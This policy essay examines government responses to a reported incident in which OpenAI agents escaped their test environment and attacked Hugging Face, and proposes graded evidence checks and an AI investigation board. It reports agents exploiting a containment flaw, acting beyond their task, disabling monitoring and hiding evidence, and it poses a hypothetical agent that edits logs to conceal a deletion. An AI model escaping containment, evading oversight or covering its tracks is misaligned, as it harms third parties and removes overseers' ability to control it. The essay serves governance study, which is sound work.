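State attorneys general could start asking questions without a new law. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had told OpenAI to keep everything relating to the intrusion. This fitted the evidence better than any other early response, because it placed little burden on OpenAI and did not depend on any particular explanation, while a delay could have meant losing records for good. Alabama had opened its own investigation by 26 August, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

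Campaigners wanted federal investigations as well. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter asking the administration to work with independent auditors to find out how the break-in happened and whether existing safeguards were adequate. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked for a congressional investigation. But it also called the break-in a "historic inflection point" and urged Congress to establish safeguards, without saying which ones should wait for the investigation's results.

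The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, used stronger powers. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed an inquiry that began that summer. The agency had reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency wanted testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

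A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence or testify, so the company cannot choose what investigators see, whereas OpenAI largely chose what Wijk and colleagues saw. Investigators could also learn things from internal emails and testimony that they cannot learn from server logs, such as who knew about the June warnings and why the tests continued. But the FTC is looking for broken promises to consumers, and may never ask why the agents behaved as they did. Anthropic said that the inquiry could be expensive and could force changes to its models. Readers may also take the subpoenas as a sign of guilt, though the agency issues them to find out whether there is a case.

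California also investigated before it acted. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began looking into OpenAI after the attack and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that the company's promises about safety were deceptive and that its practices are a public nuisance, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it is a weak defence to the claim that its promises were deceptive. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what OpenAI knew in June and early July, which a court can examine.

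### Was speed justified?

People who wanted fast action could point out that the warnings had come true. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, as saying that no person had been directing the agents, nobody had intended the attack and it had done real harm. All three claims held up. Most of what emerged in August, including the missed warnings and the number of agents involved, made the incident look worse. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued that further break-ins by AI agents had made the matter more urgent.

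The best argument for acting quickly is independent of Hugging Face. In June the Commerce Department used export controls, designed for trade, to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline after concluding that their safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had to disable them for everyone, including its own staff, and the restrictions lasted two weeks. Lieu wrote in an opinion article that the government had no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a complete shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he added. This is a good reason to write rules for emergency orders soon, but also carefully, and the FRONTIER Act's conditions address this problem better than those in Lieu's own bill.

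In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) accepts that the break-in was real but thinks OpenAI's publicity distorted the response. The company, which was preparing to go public, had switched off its own safeguards and built a test environment that failed, but its announcement made this sound like a story about astonishingly capable models. Lawmakers who accept that version will want a kill switch, because it addresses a machine that is too powerful. Klonick thinks they should instead require incident reports, outside audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to third parties. The wrong rule could also be hard to undo, and she gives the example of website cookie notices, which persist although they achieve little.

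The August reports describe missed warnings that support much of this. But Klonick goes too far when she writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that confined them, then went on to an attack they recognised as outside their task. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, sensibly replies that a company can be to blame for its models' behaviour without fully controlling them. He also doubts that any publicity could be worth the risk of a model attacking other companies.

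A third group worried that punishment would lead companies to keep quiet. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes the business professor Timothy Laseter, who thinks the worst result would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear of "punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns". No American law clearly required OpenAI to disclose the break-in, and the company's own reports supplied much of what is now known. Bonta's lawsuit cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, so a rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to publish such things.

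However, OpenAI's openness is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. By the time OpenAI went public, Hugging Face had told the police about the attack and had found the address of an internal OpenAI server, so the secret would probably not have lasted. An incident with no outside victim is a better test, and OpenAI did not publish its June warnings until August. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) added Meta as a third company.

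Chris Parker, another professor whom Buie-Moltz quotes, compares the problem to product recalls, where companies have reasons to come forward and face real consequences if they don't. Both bills take a similar approach. The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential, and the Kill Switch Act would have officials consider voluntary disclosure when they set a penalty. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice first and add details once the incident is under control. These measures would protect companies that report honestly but would not depend on every company doing so.

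### How close was this to the 1980s?

Lawmakers in 2026 had much better evidence than those who passed the ritual-abuse laws. Idaho passed its law before anyone had established how the baby found near Rupert had died, whereas both companies had confirmed the Hugging Face break-in before either bill appeared. The ritual-abuse laws closely followed the allegations, including details such as coffins and mock marriages, but the allegations were mostly unsupported. The Kill Switch Act's supporters cited a real event, but the bill's wording may well exclude it, so even a legislator who had every fact about the break-in right could have voted for a remedy that would not have prevented it.

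So far, most of the official responses have been easy to reverse, unlike the 20 years John Stoll spent in prison. The bills are still in committee, where Trahan has already proposed a major change to hers, and a demand to preserve records does no lasting damage if the suspicion behind it proves wrong.

A mistake would also harm different people. Kern County's defendants were mostly ordinary parents and neighbours, and the children suffered as well. OpenAI has the money and lawyers to defend itself, but its customers might not, and a mistaken shutdown could stop a hospital or a small business from using software it depends on. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders. Waiting to act also harms people. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, yet it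 had to detect the attack, stop it and rebuild its security while OpenAI had not yet noticed.

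## What checks should a report pass before it changes policy?

Kenneth Lanning argued that how much corroboration a ritual abuse allegation needs depends on the consequences of acting on it. This rule applies equally well to AI incident reports. Criminal law already works this way, as Lanning noted in the *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse*. American police can open an investigation on reasonable suspicion, but they need probable cause to arrest somebody, and a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to send that person to prison. Lanning added that acting on an alleged crime always requires more than "the victim alleged it and it is possible".

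Many AI incident reports start at about that level. Someone has made an allegation that could be true, because agents have done similar things before. A regulator can reasonably ask a company to save its records on that basis, but a legislature that passed a permanent law would repeat Idaho's mistake.

### A graded procedure

The procedure below combines methods from child-abuse investigation, AI research and accident investigation. It is not an official standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

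Suppose a customer complains to a regulator that a bookkeeping agent deleted her invoices and then edited a log to hide it. These are two claims, and good evidence that the agent deleted the invoices may be no evidence that it tried to hide the deletion.

The regulator should first have the earliest records saved, before anyone asks the agent to explain itself. These include the customer's original message, the full transcript, the server logs and the agent's instructions. The company should also keep the exact version of the model, since developers replace models often and a newer one may behave differently. Interviewers who follow the NICHD protocol protect a child's first account in much the same way. The logs may also need guarding. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), the group argued in October that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as critical to security, because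 AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

The regulator then traces how each record reached it. If the customer sent a cropped screenshot, an inspector should compare it with the company's copy of the session and note anything missing from either. The company has an interest in the outcome too, so the inspector should read the log on the original system where possible instead of accepting an extract.

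Suppose two more customers report the same thing. The regulator has to find out whether there were three incidents, one incident that three people saw, or one post that two people repeated. It can ask each customer what they saw themselves and what they had read before they complained. Duplicates can still be useful. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the official database. They added details to another 7%, which someone else had also submitted, without raising the number of collisions counted.

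Researchers should next rerun the model, if they can, to see whether it edits a log again. An edit would show only that the model has a tendency to do this, and researchers may learn very little if they don't see one. If an agent edits logs once in every 1,000 runs, researchers will miss the behavior in 100 reruns about 90% of the time. They would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one edit.

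The claim of concealment needs the most care, because log entries can disappear for other reasons. Many systems delete old entries automatically, or an employee might have tidied up the file. Automatic deletion would have removed other customers' entries from the same period, whereas an agent hiding one mistake would probably have removed only its own. Investigators should write down such predictions before they look at the evidence, or they may treat every result as a sign of guilt, as some believers in satanic crime did. They can then use model forensics to test explanations that involve the model's reasoning. Sometimes the cause is mundane. An article in Lawfare describes a 2016 system failure that took months to trace to a poorly built system and an amateur attack, with no foreign adversary involved and no data stolen.

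Finally, the regulator publishes its findings and states how confident it is in each claim. It might be very confident that the agent deleted the invoices and much less confident that it tried to hide this. It should explain what evidence would change its conclusions, and correct any mistakes where readers of the original will see the correction. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate statement about the cause of a major break-in uncorrected for months. Lanning's practical reason for being careful was that people who had exaggerated the number of children abducted by strangers lost their credibility when better figures appeared and, he thought, damaged the credibility of the real problem too.

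How many of these checks a decision needs depends on how much harm it would do if the report were wrong.

| Decision | What to do first |
|---|---|
| Tell a company to preserve its records | Confirm that the claim is specific and that the records probably exist |
| Restrict a product for a few days | Save the records, check provenance, and search quickly for copies of the same report |
| Issue a public warning that names the product | As above, plus find at least one independent source and state what is unconfirmed |
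| Pass a permanent rule that relies on the report | Complete every check, using someone who can see the full records |

Some laws do not depend on any particular report. A legislature may require companies to report incidents because it knows too little about such incidents, and that reason would still hold if a report of one famous incident turned out to be wrong. The last row applies to rules that would lose their justification if the report were false.

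### Three reports or three copies?

To see how much independence matters, suppose that before any complaints arrive, the odds that the bookkeeping agent edits logs to hide mistakes are 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. Suppose also that a complaint is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 5. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, each independent complaint multiplies the odds by 5.

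- One report: 1/100 × 5 = 5/100, a probability of 5 ÷ 105, or about 5%.
- Three independent reports: 1/100 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/100, a probability of 125 ÷ 225, or about 56%.

Three copies of one report multiply the odds by 5 only once, so the probability stays at about 5%. An official who mistook the copies for independent reports would think the claim more likely true than false.

Real reports often fall between these extremes. If the second and third customers had read the first complaint before making their own, each of their complaints might have a likelihood ratio of only 2. The odds would then be 20 to 100, a probability of about 17%.

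The calculation assumes that every report is equally strong and that the reports are linked only by whether the claim is true. Reports from three customers who had never met would violate the second assumption if all three had relied on the agent's own explanation of the missing entries.

The likelihood ratio is easy to overestimate when a product has many users. Among ten million customers, three may well complain by mistake even if the agent never edits a log, so three complaints might barely change the odds. People may also disagree about the starting odds. If those are 1 to 1,000, three independent reports raise the probability to only 11%, but if they are 1 to 10, the same reports raise it to 93%.

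Further checks can also lower the probability. Suppose investigators search protected logs that would have had a 90% chance of revealing the edits if the claim were true, and they find nothing. Finding nothing is a tenth as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds, which were 125:100 after three independent reports, therefore fall to 12.5:100, and the probability drops from 56% to about 11%.

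### How likely is likely enough?

A regulator also has to weigh the cost of acting. One simple rule is to act when the probability that the claim is true is greater than the cost of the measure divided by the harm it would prevent.

Suppose the harm would be 50 units, where a unit could be a million dollars. Making the agent ask permission before it deletes anything might cost 1 unit, so it is worth doing if the probability of the harm is above 1/50, or 2%. Taking the agent off the market for a year might cost 20 units, so the probability would need to be above 20/50, or 40%.

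| Evidence | Probability | Require permission (needs 2%) | Withdraw for a year (needs 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1% | No | No |
| One report, or three copies of it | 5% | Yes | No |
| Three reports, two of them influenced by the first | 17% | Yes | No |
| Three independent reports | 56% | Yes | Yes |

A single unchecked complaint can therefore justify a cheap precaution, but no number of copies can justify the expensive one.

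The rule assumes that the measure would prevent all of the harm if the claim were true, that it would do no good otherwise, and that its downsides would be the same either way. The first assumption is often wrong. If withdrawing the agent would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises from 40% to 80%, and even three independent reports are not enough. Lawmakers can easily overlook how much of the harm a measure would prevent, as the AI Kill Switch Act suggests, because arguments about an incident tend to focus on whether it happened.

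The rule also leaves out the possibility of learning more. If a month's investigation could greatly raise or lower the probability, the regulator will usually do best to take the minor precaution now and postpone the more burdensome decision.

Claims of enormous harm cause the most trouble. If somebody warns of 10,000 units of harm, the threshold for the expensive measure falls to 0.2%. That is below the 1% probability that applied before anyone had complained, so a regulator could withdraw the product with no evidence. Believers in satanic cults made claims on this scale, alleging tens of thousands of murders. The regulator should ask for evidence of the size of the harm as well as of the incident. An edited log is weak evidence that an agent could cause a catastrophe, so the probability of harm on that scale may be far below 1%. But some dangers are both unlikely and enormous, and a regulator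 who took precautions only against probable ones would miss them.

Nobody should use this rule to decide whether a person is guilty. It adds up harms and benefits regardless of whom they affect, so a prosecutor in Kern County could have used it to justify imprisoning someone who was probably innocent.

### What existing bodies verify

Several institutions handle large numbers of uncertain reports, and they differ greatly in how much they check. Two US health agencies started the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in 1990. Like Britain's Yellow Card scheme, it collects reports of suspected side effects. Anyone can report an illness that followed a vaccination. People often quote the raw totals as if the vaccine had caused every case.

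The system helped officials identify a vaccine risk in 1999. By July, it had received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in infants after a new rotavirus vaccine, and health officials recommended suspending the vaccine that month. Further studies supported the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. The 15 reports did not prove by themselves that the vaccine was the cause, but officials took a reversible step and investigated before making it permanent.

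Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In the conference version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2026) call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, had the space agency NASA run the system. Airline staff have less to fear from NASA, which can keep them anonymous and offer some protection from penalties, though not for accidents or crimes.

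After NASA removes the names from its reports, nobody can go back to a pilot with more questions. The reports are therefore good for spotting hazards but poor for proving what happened on a particular flight. With a similar service for AI companies, the OpenAI staff who found in June 2026 that agents were using an internal system as a message board could have warned outsiders about it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

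The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents in depth. It can demand documents and testimony, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. It cannot regulate, so it can only recommend changes. Outside experts and the companies involved can take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate. Taking part also gives a manufacturer a chance to steer an inquiry into its own product, so the board has to keep control of the conclusions.

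| Body | What it checks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System | Follows up some serious reports, and looks for unusual patterns | Alert the health agencies, which can change their advice |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Reads reports and may call the reporter, but does not investigate the event | Issue safety alerts |
| NTSB | Establishes the probable cause of an accident from physical evidence, records and interviews | Compel evidence and make recommendations |
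| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 2026 | Examined agents' behaviour over about a week, using records that OpenAI supplied | Publish findings, after OpenAI's redactions |

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power and medicine. They sorted the systems by purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report.

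A reporting system's purpose matters most because it affects nearly all the other choices. Few systems both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* similarly proposes combining compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from the public under a common standard.

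Wei and Heim also write that letting the public report to regulators has been shown to improve product safety. They cite only one 2004 paper for this, so the claim is better treated as plausible than established. Reports from the public do at least reach regulators that might prefer not to receive them. Some agencies avoid asking for incident reports because a large number might make the agency look bad.

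Several groups want the US government to set up a national database of AI incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists a Stanford institute and the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, among the supporters. A database would help companies notice when others have had the same problem. But if nobody checks the entries, it will have the same duplicates and disputed causes as existing public databases.

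### An investigation board for AI

The Hugging Face case shows the limits of a body without legal powers. On 28 July, four weeks before it reported on OpenAI's agents, METR published its requirements for a proper outside investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

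Wijk and colleagues got much less than that at OpenAI. They could not run the research prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterwards. That may have been a sensible safety measure, but it kept them from reproducing the behaviour.

In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what the researchers could see (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also requested a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. He asked OpenAI to reply by 24 September, but a letter from one senator is not binding.

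In early September Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body modelled on the NTSB. In a Guardian article, summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the break-in. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside specialists such as METR. To protect companies, it would investigate only after a clearly defined trigger and keep to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face overlapping inquiries.

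This is probably the best available model, though the trigger needs careful wording. Observable events would work well, such as an agent entering another organisation's computers without permission, or staff being unable to stop the agent. Deception, which California's reporting law uses as a trigger, would be a poor one.

Giving one agency priority also carries a risk, because much of the confidence in the Hugging Face findings comes from separate records and investigators. The agency should go first, but it should later let other researchers see as much of the evidence as it safely can.

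An AI board would also need the power to make companies keep a secure copy of any model involved in a serious incident, so that investigators can test it in an isolated environment. The NTSB doesn't need this power because wreckage remains after a crash. A company can retrain or delete a model within days, and a written description of the old version is a poor substitute for running it.

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, established in 2022, had members from government and private companies. It produced several useful reports but had no power to compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating a Chinese hacking campaign. A new board would be safer from dismissal if Congress created it and gave its members fixed terms.

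DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, that lawmakers from both parties had proposed such a board after a series of technology failures. States could act without waiting for Congress. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a standard procedure that the Aspen Policy Academy, a non-partisan training programme, has drawn up for officials in Utah. A state office could investigate a faulty benefits system quite well, but it might struggle to examine an unreleased model in another state.

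### Emergencies and manufactured doubt

Careful checking can be too slow for an emergency. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and the NTSB often needs more than a year. During an ongoing attack, nobody should wait for a rerun of the model before disconnecting it. The graded procedure allows for this by requiring few checks for a short suspension. But an emergency measure should have an end date, so that officials must review the evidence again before renewing it.

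Investigators can also publish in stages. METR suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts, and the NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about a month. An early report should cover only facts such as times, systems and damage, and leave motive until later.

Governments can prepare before they know which dangers are real. In an essay on "radical optionality", Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid overregulating now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they may need. The institute's site (LawAI 2026) also quotes Arnold's call for compulsory incident reporting backed by the power to investigate. An investigation board fits this approach well because its staff would take time to recruit and it would be useful whether the next alarming report turned out to be true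 or false.

Companies might exploit the procedure by endlessly demanding more tests. A 1969 internal memo at an American tobacco company included the phrase "doubt is our product". An AI developer has an advantage that tobacco companies lacked, because it may hold nearly all the evidence. The regulator should therefore announce its deadlines and standard of proof before it sees the results.

A regulator could borrow the two-stage burden of proof from New Jersey's taint hearings. A person who reports an incident would need only some evidence. The developer would then have to produce its records. If it had deleted logs it should have kept, the regulator could assume they would have supported the complaint. That assumption would be unfair to a small company that had never been required to keep logs, so the requirement has to come first.

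### Disclosure, trade secrets and privacy

Fear of punishment may keep companies quiet about incidents, but legal protection like the NTSB's could reduce that fear. American law bars people from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can use the underlying facts. An AI board's reports could have the same protection. Regulators and courts could still punish a company on evidence they had gathered themselves. Companies would also have some reason to fear disclosure, because lawyers could use a published report to work out where to look for evidence.

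Companies also have good reasons to worry about trade secrets, because outside investigators need access to unreleased models and training details, and the investigators' own security may fail. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models, though it believed that nobody had obtained sensitive information. A company could reasonably insist that investigators work on its premises and take away no copies of a model, as long as it did not choose which records they saw.

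Users' privacy needs separate protection, because a developer may consent to an investigation when its customers have not. Transcripts may contain medical details, business plans or messages about other people. Investigators can often begin with technical logs and ask for the text of conversations only when they need it. They can remove names before publishing, but removing them too early would make it impossible to tell whether three complaints came from three people. The board could replace each name with a code and keep the key, which would let it find duplicates without revealing who had complained.
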